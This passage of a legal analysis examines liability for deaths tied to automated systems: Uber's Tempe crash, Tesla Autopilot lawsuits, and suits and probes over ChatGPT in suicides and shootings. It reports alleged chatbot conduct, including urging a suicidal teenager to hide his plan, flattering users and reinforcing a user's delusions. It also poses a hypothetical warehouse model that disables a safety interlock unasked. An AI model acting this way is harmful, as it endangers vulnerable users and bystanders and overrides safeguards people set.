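After a death, the developer would probably blame the operator who misread the alarm. Under the Paris appeal court's approach, that defence would fail if the developer had negligently left operators unprepared for the alarm. A prosecutor might therefore do better to focus on a missing warning than on the decision not to retrain the model, because a retrained model might also have switched off the interlock.

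The prosecutor would still have to prove that a warning would have changed what the customer did. The Airbus case included some evidence of how airlines responded to information. Air France drew up its plan to replace the probes 12 days after Airbus sent it the favourable test results, and Air Caraïbes decided to replace its own after two incidents. A developer's records of what customers did after earlier safety notices could give a court similar evidence.

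## Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot

Uber and Tesla relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over when their software made a mistake, much as Airbus relied on pilots to cope when its speed sensors failed. In three fatal crashes in Arizona and Florida in 2018 and 2019, that person did not take over in time. Prosecutors charged Uber's driver but not Uber. In Florida, one court refused to let a dead driver's family seek punitive damages from Tesla, and another upheld a jury's award of $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

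### Five seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona. It was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road well away from any crosswalk.

The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next. The table is based on its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

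| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path that would cross the car's |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still, then that she would move along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Switched between the same two predictions |
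| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still, then that she would move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Placed her in the car's path, registered an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a new object each time it reclassified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

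Uber had trained its human operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. People at Uber therefore foresaw the hazard, though it is less clear whether anyone senior knew that the software made no allowance for it.

### The brakes and the second operator

Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during the pause. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

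Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were also off, because they shut down whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard Volvo either missed a dummy or hit it much more slowly.

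When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequencies and kept Volvo's automatic braking system on. American courts generally do not admit evidence of later repairs to prove fault, but they may admit it to show that a precaution was possible if the company disputes that.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behaviour. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber said a new tablet had simplified the recording and the change let it run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on using phones. It fired nine and retrained the rest. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers usually checked the video only after someone reported a problem.

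The operator in Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. She spent about a third of her driving time looking down towards the centre console, and looked up one second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision and a failure to guard against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division or formal safety plan.

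Some of the evidence helps Uber. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. None involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

### Warnings from Uber's staff

The technology news site The Information reported that December that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's test operation, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He wrote that the cars were routinely in accidents, usually because of operators' poor behaviour or the technology, and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. That rate is hard to reconcile with 37 incidents in a year and a half, unless Miller was also counting cars under manual control.

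In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, also alleged that an Uber programme manager had telephoned the police to say that the company ignored known risks to get more cars on the road. According to the motion, the manager also described an email in which Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wrote that the company could afford mistakes but "can't afford to slow down".

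The call and the email both came after the crash. If the account is accurate, the email is evidence of Khosrowshahi's attitude, but it cannot prove what he knew beforehand. Miller's message is much better evidence of foresight, because senior people received it before the crash.

### A charge for the operator

Maricopa County had once taken part in a safety campaign with Uber, so the case went to prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She did not explain why, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019).

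Polk probably knew that the car's automatic braking was off. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) recalled that federal investigators had found this soon after the crash. But the NTSB did not adopt its full findings until eight months after her letter. Arizona's lack of rules may also have influenced her. The state required no special permit for such tests, so she could not cite a permit condition that Uber had broken. An operator who was not watching the road was also much simpler to prosecute than a company whose managers had each made a small part of the decision.

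A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty (Insurance Journal, 2020). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead and received three years of supervised probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. The court left the offence undesignated, so it could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

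Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Vasquez therefore admitted a more blameworthy state of mind than the original charge required, but the offence was a lesser one because endangerment does not require proof that she caused the death.

Vasquez's lawyers had denied the police's belief that she was watching a television programme. They said she was only listening to it on her personal phone, and was looking down at a work phone on which Uber required her to follow messages. If so, Uber had helped to distract her. But Vasquez had told NTSB investigators that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the tablet, which recorded no such use. Her plea meant no jury had to resolve the contradiction. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that Uber had also settled quickly with Herzberg's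 family.

### Did senior managers tolerate the danger?

Stamp (2024), in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, argues that Arizona should have prosecuted Uber for negligent homicide. She cites the flawed technology and what she calls Uber's non-existent safety culture. She also writes that the state's legislators and courts have consistently supported criminal penalties for companies guilty of negligent homicide.

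As CIPPIC summarises it, her claim is that Uber's high managerial agents tolerated recklessness. This requires proof of two different states of mind, because the homicide requires only negligence, while reckless tolerance requires awareness by a senior manager. Many of the NTSB's criticisms support only a finding of negligence. For instance, it concluded that Uber "did not adequately recognize" the risk of complacency, which suggests that managers failed to notice it.

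The 18 phone violations are better evidence of awareness. Managers who knew about them knew that operators sometimes looked away, yet Uber kept operators alone in their cars and rarely checked the video. A prosecutor could argue that Vasquez committed negligent homicide and that her superiors had tolerated the behaviour that led to it. The Paris appeal court's reasoning about unprepared pilots would help the prosecutor argue causation, since a company that leaves one person to watch a machine for hours is partly responsible when that person stops watching.

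Uber could answer that it did not tolerate violations, because it had fired or retrained every operator it caught committing one. The NTSB also does not say which managers knew of the violations. Miller's email did reach senior people, but they had only five days to act on it, compared with the 41 days at issue in Indiana's prosecution of Ford.

Before prosecutors charged Vasquez, Morgan wrote in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* that it was unlikely anyone at Uber apart from the operator had committed a crime. Stamp's case for a full investigation of the managers is stronger. But on the public evidence, a conviction would have been difficult without emails or testimony showing that a particular senior person understood the danger to pedestrians.

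A frontier developer that relies on people to approve an AI agent's actions should expect similar questions. If its records show reviewers approving hundreds of actions without reading them, it cannot safely count on their approval for protection.

### Florida's manslaughter test

In March 2019, Jeremy Banner switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, about ten seconds before his Model 3 hit a truck turning across a Florida highway. The car went under the trailer and he died instantly. Autopilot had not braked, and the car had detected no input from Banner for eight seconds. He had set the speed to 69 miles an hour, 14 above the limit.

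His estate sued Tesla for compensation and then asked to add a claim for punitive damages, which in Florida requires a judge's permission. The trial judge gave permission, but a state appeal court reversed that decision on 26 February 2025. Judge Kuntz's opinion (2025) in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* applied a rule from older Florida cases that negligence warrants punitive damages only if it would support a manslaughter conviction.

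The Florida Supreme Court had used this rule in *Chrysler v. Wolmer* (1986) to reject a $3 million award over a fuel tank that exploded after a rear-end collision. Five years earlier, the California court in the Pinto case had required only conscious disregard of probable injury. The Florida court also held that "gross negligence", which it used to mean fault between ordinary carelessness and wilful misconduct, was not enough. Florida's current statute allows punitive damages for "gross negligence", but defines it more strictly, as recklessness amounting to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's lives, safety or rights.

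Kuntz took the details of the test from Florida's standard jury instruction on manslaughter. The defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, that its conduct was "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". A company can therefore meet the test without having noticed the danger. Plaintiffs will find it harder to prove that such harm was "likely". A model that disables a safety interlock in three runs out of a thousand may create a substantial risk under the Model Penal Code, but a Florida judge could still find that death was not likely. The test matters beyond cars because Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026.

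### Eight incidents and many warnings

Banner's estate cited eight earlier collisions that Autopilot had failed to prevent while it was on, some of which caused severe injury or death. It also cited warnings from the NTSB and the federal car safety regulator, and an expert who listed up to twenty ways in which Tesla had caused Banner's death. The trial judge thought this evidence was enough to support a claim that Tesla knew Autopilot could miss crossing traffic and had neither fixed the problem nor limited the system to roads without such traffic.

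The appeal judges gave more weight to what Tesla had told drivers. According to the manual, the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and could not detect every object, especially above 50 miles an hour. Before he first used the steering feature, Banner had to accept a notice that Tesla had designed the feature for highways with a central divider and no cross-traffic. Each time he switched it on, a message appeared telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. Kuntz wrote that such warnings were normal in the industry, and that Autopilot was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards.

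This reasoning makes sense if the warnings change what drivers do, because a company that believes its customers will watch the road has reason to think a crash is unlikely. But the earlier incidents were evidence that some customers did not watch the road, and the opinion does not explain why eight incidents were too few or too different. The notice about cross-traffic also shows that Tesla had foreseen the hazard that killed Banner.

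Kuntz added that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that "did not exist", which is too broad as a description of the industry. General Motors had sold its Super Cruise system since 2017, with a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and software that confined the system to mapped, divided highways. Super Cruise was available in only one Cadillac, so it did not establish an industry custom, but it showed that both precautions were feasible.

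### The jury in Miami

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after Banner's crash, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through a T-intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles an hour. Autopilot was on, and he was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

Their lawyers argued at the federal trial that Autopilot was defective because it failed to detect the parked vehicle and brake. They also said that Tesla had exaggerated the system's abilities and so encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. In their view, the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road and used a camera to check that McGee was watching. Tesla replied that it had never offered Autopilot as a substitute for an attentive driver.

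Tesla tried to keep evidence of other Autopilot crashes out of the trial, saying they were too different, but Judge Beth Bloom disagreed. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* reports that she called the plaintiffs' use of some statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, "misleading" and "manipulative" because they had taken the statements out of context. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data that the car had recorded just before the crash. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

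Jurors could award punitive damages only if they found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Bloom's instruction defined intentional misconduct as going ahead despite knowing that the conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable. She took the definition of gross negligence from Florida's statute. According to Hanson Bridgett, the gross negligence instruction did not require jurors to decide whether death or serious injury was likely, the point on which Banner's estate had lost.

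On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages were about 0.02 percent of Tesla's estimated market value of $1 trillion, a hundred times the percentage that Hanson Bridgett gives.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported.

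### The appeal to the Eleventh Circuit

Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, the court had not yet ruled and Tesla's supporters were still filing briefs, so the award should not be treated as settled law.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, blames McGee, who was pressing the accelerator and so overriding the car's safety features. The brief says that the plaintiffs identified no car sold in 2019 that would have prevented the crash. It also objects that Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance, and that this would discourage companies from developing technology that saves lives.

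Tesla's best legal argument against any punitive damages is *Banner*, which concerned the same product and many of the same warnings. A federal court applying Florida law must normally follow Florida's appeal courts unless it has good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, would go further and rule out punitive damages in a case like this if the manufacturer met industry standards, tried to reduce the risks, or was less to blame than someone else. The plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of fault, so the jury made no separate findings about how blameworthy Tesla was.

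Those limits would protect companies too much. A manufacturer can take some safety measures while ignoring the most important danger, and another person's larger share of the blame does not show what the manufacturer knew. The Foundation itself cites a 2022 ruling that compliance with industry standards weighs against punitive damages but may not be decisive on its own. Compliance also helps a defendant only to the extent that the standards address the hazard. Tesla's supporters rely on the industry's numbered levels of automation, but these describe how a car and its driver divide the work, not how reliably the car must brake.

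The plaintiffs can point to the jury's finding that Autopilot was defective and to Bloom's view of the evidence. Their lawyer, Adam Boumel, says that Tesla put the system on American roads "before it was ready and before it was safe". McGee's carelessness is also consistent with their case, because they argued that Tesla's claims about Autopilot had encouraged it.

Tesla seems to have the better argument on the amount of punitive damages. Florida caps most punitive awards at three times the compensation. Bloom applied that cap to the full $129 million, for a maximum of $387 million. The Chamber wants it applied only to Tesla's share, which would lower the maximum to about $127.7 million and cut the award by about $72 million. In a 2023 tobacco case, the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive damages with the compensation left after a reduction for shared fault. The Chamber also argues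 that the US Constitution requires a lower figure, because the award is almost five times Tesla's share.

### Why similar knowledge led to different results

Tesla knew much the same about Autopilot when Banner died as when McGee crashed eight weeks later. Florida law governed both claims, but Bloom's definition of gross negligence apparently left out the likelihood of death or serious injury that the appeal court had required. The Eleventh Circuit may have to decide whether the two courts stated the same test in different words or the jury applied one that was easier to meet.

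Banner had bought Autopilot and accepted Tesla's warnings, and the company could describe him as a software engineer who understood cars. Benavides and Angulo, however, had never agreed to use the system, and no warning on McGee's screen could have alerted them. This does not change what Tesla knew, but it makes a defence based on warnings less persuasive in their case.

The stage of each case mattered at least as much. Banner's estate was asking permission to make a claim, and three appeal judges assessed its written evidence for themselves. In Miami, jurors heard the witnesses and decided whom to believe. Bloom then had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the same verdict, as the California judges had in the Ford case. In the Uber case, only a prosecutor's office reviewed the evidence against the company.

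In the warehouse example, the developer could warn its customers to keep someone watching the model. Under *Banner*, this warning would greatly help the developer defend against a claim for punitive damages in Florida, especially if its competitors gave the same warning. But the worker reaching into the conveyor might never have seen the warning, and the wording could prove that the developer had foreseen the failure. If the developer promised in its sales brochure that the model could run a warehouse unattended, a jury could reasonably conclude that it expected customers to ignore the warning.

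## Deaths linked to ChatGPT and the role of the user

In the lawsuits over ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the user often acted deliberately, unlike the inattentive drivers Tesla could point to. Some people killed themselves after long conversations with it, and others killed someone else. Bereaved families and several governments say that OpenAI shares the blame. As of early December 2026, almost everything the public knew about what the company foresaw came from those plaintiffs and press reports, not from court findings.

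### What Adam Raine's parents say OpenAI knew

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They say that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and helped with a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted someone to notice his plan and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the evidence hidden.

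The Raines are suing for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. They could win compensation on any of these claims without proving that anyone at OpenAI foresaw such a death, because foresight matters mainly for punitive damages.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present its own new models. The parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week to launch first, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. If so, he knew that the tests were incomplete, but not necessarily what full tests would have found. The team that reportedly called its work "squeezed" assessed catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. Even a full round of those tests might not have detected that a model would encourage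 a suicidal teenager over hundreds of messages.

An amended complaint from October 2025 adds a claim that OpenAI changed its written rules on how its models handle self-harm. Earlier rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss the subject. The parents allege that, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model not to end such conversations, while still forbidding it to encourage self-harm. They say that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide from its list of forbidden subjects and told the model to take extra care instead.

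The rule change is better evidence of foresight than the short tests, because whoever rewrote the rules must have thought about suicidal users. The parents' lawyers now allege intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference. Recklessness fits the allegation better, because a company can change a safety rule without wanting anyone to die. OpenAI could also say that abruptly ending a conversation may leave a suicidal person worse off. The dispute would then be over whether the company had a good reason for the change and what its staff expected to happen.

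The parents also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. An automated flag does not show that a person was aware of the risk. If no employee read the flagged messages, the flags are better evidence of foreseeability, since a reasonable company might have had somebody read those messages. To prove wilful blindness, the parents would need to show that staff suspected what the flags meant and deliberately avoided checking.

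OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had not caused Adam's death and that he had misused the product. Its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and everyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he began using it. The reminders show that OpenAI had a safeguard, but also that the safeguard repeatedly failed to end the dangerous conversation.

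No court has decided who is right. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the case with eleven others on 3 February, against the Raines' wishes and with OpenAI's support, and paused them all until a single judge could take over. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told that judge, Ethan Schulman, to expect 50 or more suits, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. There were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

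### Florida accuses Altman of recklessness

On 17 April 2025, six days after Adam Raine's death, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Police arrested a student, Phoenix Ikner. State prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 after reading Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. According to the state, he asked how many victims would bring national attention and when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT answered. Minutes before the shooting, it allegedly explained how his gun worked.

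OpenAI says that it was not responsible and is cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). In late September, prosecutors were still considering charges and had not announced any (WFSU, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had by then also proposed new criminal penalties for chatbot companies (Rohrer, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*, 2026).

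The Florida Attorney General's Office filed a separate civil *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June. It makes ten claims, including negligence, gross negligence, defective design and unfair trade practices, and nine of them name Altman personally. The state accuses him of "reckless and willful conduct" and "utter disregard for the risk to human life". Suing him directly avoids the problem of attributing other people's knowledge to the defendant, but the state then has to prove what he himself knew.

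The complaint's main allegations about knowledge vary a good deal in strength.

| What Florida alleges | Value as evidence of foresight |
|---|---|
| A 2023 OpenAI report said that GPT-4 might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. | Strong, because it is OpenAI's own statement about this kind of harm. But the report also described training to reduce such answers. |
| Altman said in public that AI could design pathogens, hack computers or end the world. | Weak, because these are not the harms in the lawsuit. |
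| Altman overruled staff who wanted longer safety tests of GPT-4o. | Moderate. It suggests that he knew about gaps in the testing, but not about a particular fault. |
| Altman told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. | Weak on foresight, although it could damage his credibility as a witness. |
| OpenAI promised a team working on the control of advanced AI 20 percent of its computing power and gave it 1 or 2 percent. | Evidence of the company's priorities, not of any specific danger. |
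| OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". | Weak for the 2025 deaths described above. OpenAI wrote this on 29 April 2025 about an update it had released four days earlier, after both Adam Raine's death and the shooting. |

Many of the claims about Altman come from a *New Yorker* article based on interviews, so Florida would need testimony from the people interviewed or documents that support the claims.

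The complaint also mixes foresight with foreseeability. It alleges that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of the danger, but recklessness under the Model Penal Code requires awareness. Under Florida's consumer protection statute, on which four of the claims rest, a violation is "willful" even if the defendant only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state could therefore win penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation without proving that anyone was reckless.

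If Florida seeks punitive damages, OpenAI will probably cite the *Banner* decision, which protected Tesla because the plaintiff had not shown that death or serious injury was likely. A violent death is extremely unlikely for any one ChatGPT user, but a few may be almost inevitable across hundreds of millions of users. The Florida test does not specify whether a judge should consider the risk to one user or the risk across all users.

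In September, Florida asked for a temporary order stopping OpenAI from developing new models until it adopted more safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). Eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

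### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nine people died, including the shooter. OpenAI later disclosed that it had suspended the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of disturbing conversations. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that staff discussed whether to tell the authorities but decided not to because the conversations did not meet the company's threshold for reporting, an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

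People at OpenAI reviewed this account, whereas the flags in the Raine case may never have reached a person. The reviewers knew enough to ban the user and to consider calling the police. That does not prove they foresaw a shooting, since a company can ban someone for breaking its rules without believing they will hurt anybody. A court would want to see the conversations and anything the reviewers wrote about them. OpenAI had not published the conversations when Lior wrote in April.

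OpenAI's knowledge also concerned one user, not a fault in the model. The user would have been dangerous even if ChatGPT had answered every message properly. The appropriate response would have been to alert the police, whereas a faulty model should be repaired, restricted or withdrawn. OpenAI's decision about this account is therefore weak evidence of whether it was reckless to release GPT-4o. Conversely, a company that knows its model sometimes encourages violence may not know which users will act.

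If reviewers read hundreds of flagged conversations and saw the model encouraging people in many of them, they would learn about the model as well as its users. A prosecutor could use those reviews as evidence of the developer's foresight, much as lawyers use earlier incidents in car or aircraft cases.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI over the shooting. A negligence claim based on OpenAI's failure to call the police requires a duty of care, and Canadian courts rarely require anyone to protect strangers from another adult. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a woman injured by a guest who drove home drunk. But the Court distinguished private hosts from bars, which make money from selling alcohol and can monitor how much their customers drink. OpenAI resembles a bar in both respects, although it had stopped serving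 the shooter.

The same question would arise in a criminal case, because Canada's offence of criminal negligence covers a failure to act only if the defendant had a legal duty to act, however reckless the failure was.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in psychotherapy. Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The hospital's clinicians notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that when therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious threat to an identifiable person, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lior reports that 29 states now impose such a duty, 17 allow therapists to warn but don't require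 it, and four have no rule.

Lior argues that courts could extend to AI companies a narrow version of therapists' duty to warn. Therapists owe patients strict confidentiality, which conflicts with warning others, whereas AI companies have weaker confidentiality obligations. She considers Tumbler Ridge a relatively straightforward case because software had flagged the conversations and people had reviewed them.

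The main objection to a duty to report dangerous users is scale. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had more than 700 million weekly users, according to the petition that San Francisco Superior Court granted. If one user in a million were planning an attack, a filter that caught 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users would flag 693 dangerous people and about 700,000 harmless ones. If OpenAI reported everyone flagged, about 999 of every 1,000 reports would be wrong, and the police would have the private conversations of many innocent people. A duty that began only after a trained reviewer had found a serious threat would avoid most of these mistaken reports.

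It could also encourage companies to stop reviewing conversations so that they never learn of threats. Lior expects courts to treat that as wilful blindness. She may be right about a company that switches off a working filter, but a company that never built one could plausibly say it was protecting users' privacy.

*Tarasoff* fits some of the cases much better than others. The Florida State gunman allegedly named a place but no particular victim. In a woman's federal suit over that shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If nobody at the company had read his messages, this argument is a strong answer to a *Tarasoff* claim, but it does not answer a claim that the model was defective.

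In suicide cases the user is also the person at risk. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. The son killed himself after what the complaint describes as a romantic relationship with Google's chatbot, Gemini. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California ruled that church counsellors had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide because they were not therapists. A chatbot is not a therapist either, so the defence in a case like *Gavalas* can cite this ruling. But *Nally* concerned a failure to help, and the Raines also accuse ChatGPT of making things worse.

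### When a user's choice breaks the chain

Even a company that foresaw the danger may escape liability if the user's own decision caused the death. A court would first ask whether the death would have happened without ChatGPT. Adam Raine had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, and anyone can find out elsewhere how a handgun works. The plaintiffs' best reply is to focus on encouragement and secrecy, because a search engine would not have urged Adam to hide his plan from his family.

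The court would then ask whether the user's act broke the chain of causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own choice, with exceptions such as when the person was a prisoner in the defendant's custody or when the defendant drove them to an uncontrollable impulse. Deliberate crimes by other people often break the chain too, but under the second *Restatement of Torts* they do not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a landlord who leaves a broken lock on the front door of a building with frequent break-ins cannot escape liability just because the burglar chose to come in.

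Product law similarly requires a manufacturer to make its product reasonably safe for uses it can foresee, including misuse. OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm therefore gives it limited protection. The ban and the moderation software both suggest that OpenAI had foreseen the danger, just as Tesla's notice about cross-traffic suggests that Tesla had.

How freely the user chose also matters. In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT had told him he was not crazy to suspect her of poisoning him. The English rule in *Kennedy* protects a defendant only when the other adult's decision was free, deliberate and informed. If a defendant's chatbot strengthened a user's delusions, the user's decision was hardly informed, partly because of the defendant.

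This defence would help the warehouse developer far less. Its model switched off the safety interlock without being asked, so no user chose the harm. A death from an alignment failure may therefore be easier to trace to the developer than a death in which the user wanted to hurt someone and the model complied.

### Aiding a crime and causing a death recklessly

Florida's prosecutors could try to treat OpenAI as an accomplice to the shooting. State law punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels" a crime as though they had committed it, but the accomplice must have intended the crime to happen. This intent requirement is the general rule in the United States, according to Just Security. Serving a customer despite knowing that he may be a criminal is usually not enough.

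The managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, went much further. Their staff edited advertisements for prostitution to remove the explicit wording and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted three others. Most of the charges came under a federal statute on promoting illegal businesses rather than accomplice law, but the statute also required intent to promote the crime.

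Prosecutors had less success with FedEx, which they charged in 2014 with conspiring to distribute drugs by delivering parcels for illegal online pharmacies. Federal agencies and Congress had allegedly warned the company several times. But it treated the pharmacies like its other customers, and the drug enforcement agents it dealt with had never told it to stop. The government dropped the case four days into the trial, before any ruling on the law. The case therefore shows that prosecutors found intent hard to prove, but not what a court would have required.

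The US Supreme Court ruled on a similar question in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding terrorism by letting the group use their platforms. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They held that aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing, and that the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else.

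Like Twitter and FedEx, OpenAI offers one service to a very large and mostly innocent public. ChatGPT's answers are much more specific help than a parcel delivery, however, and Just Security lists how detailed the help is among the signs of intent. If an employee had given a gunman the same answers, a jury might well infer that the employee wanted the attack to succeed. But a model has no guilty mind to attribute to the company, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting, so a charge of aiding murder would almost certainly fail.

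An accomplice is guilty of someone else's crime, so the law requires that he acted with the purpose of helping it happen. Reckless homicide does not require that purpose, because the defendant is answering for a risk he created. A company accused of recklessly releasing a model is on trial for the release, and the user's violence is part of the risk it allegedly ignored.

Courts have convicted people of manslaughter even when somebody else carried out the final act. Michelle Carter urged her boyfriend to kill himself, and in 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter. In Michigan, James and Jennifer Crumbley gave their troubled 15-year-old son access to a pistol and left him at school after staff had shown them a violent drawing he had made. He killed four students that day in 2021. A Michigan appeal court allowed the parents' prosecution in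 2023, reasoning that his attack was foreseeable and so did not break the chain of causation. Juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter in 2024, and both appealed.

Carter and the Crumbleys each knew the dangerous or vulnerable person well. OpenAI may have known nothing about the Florida State gunman, so prosecutors would have to rely on what it knew about GPT-4o. Florida's manslaughter test does not require awareness of the danger, but a general warning that a model may give advice on crimes would probably still not be enough. Reports that GPT-4o kept helping users who seemed to be planning an attack would be much more persuasive, provided OpenAI's managers had received them before April 2025.

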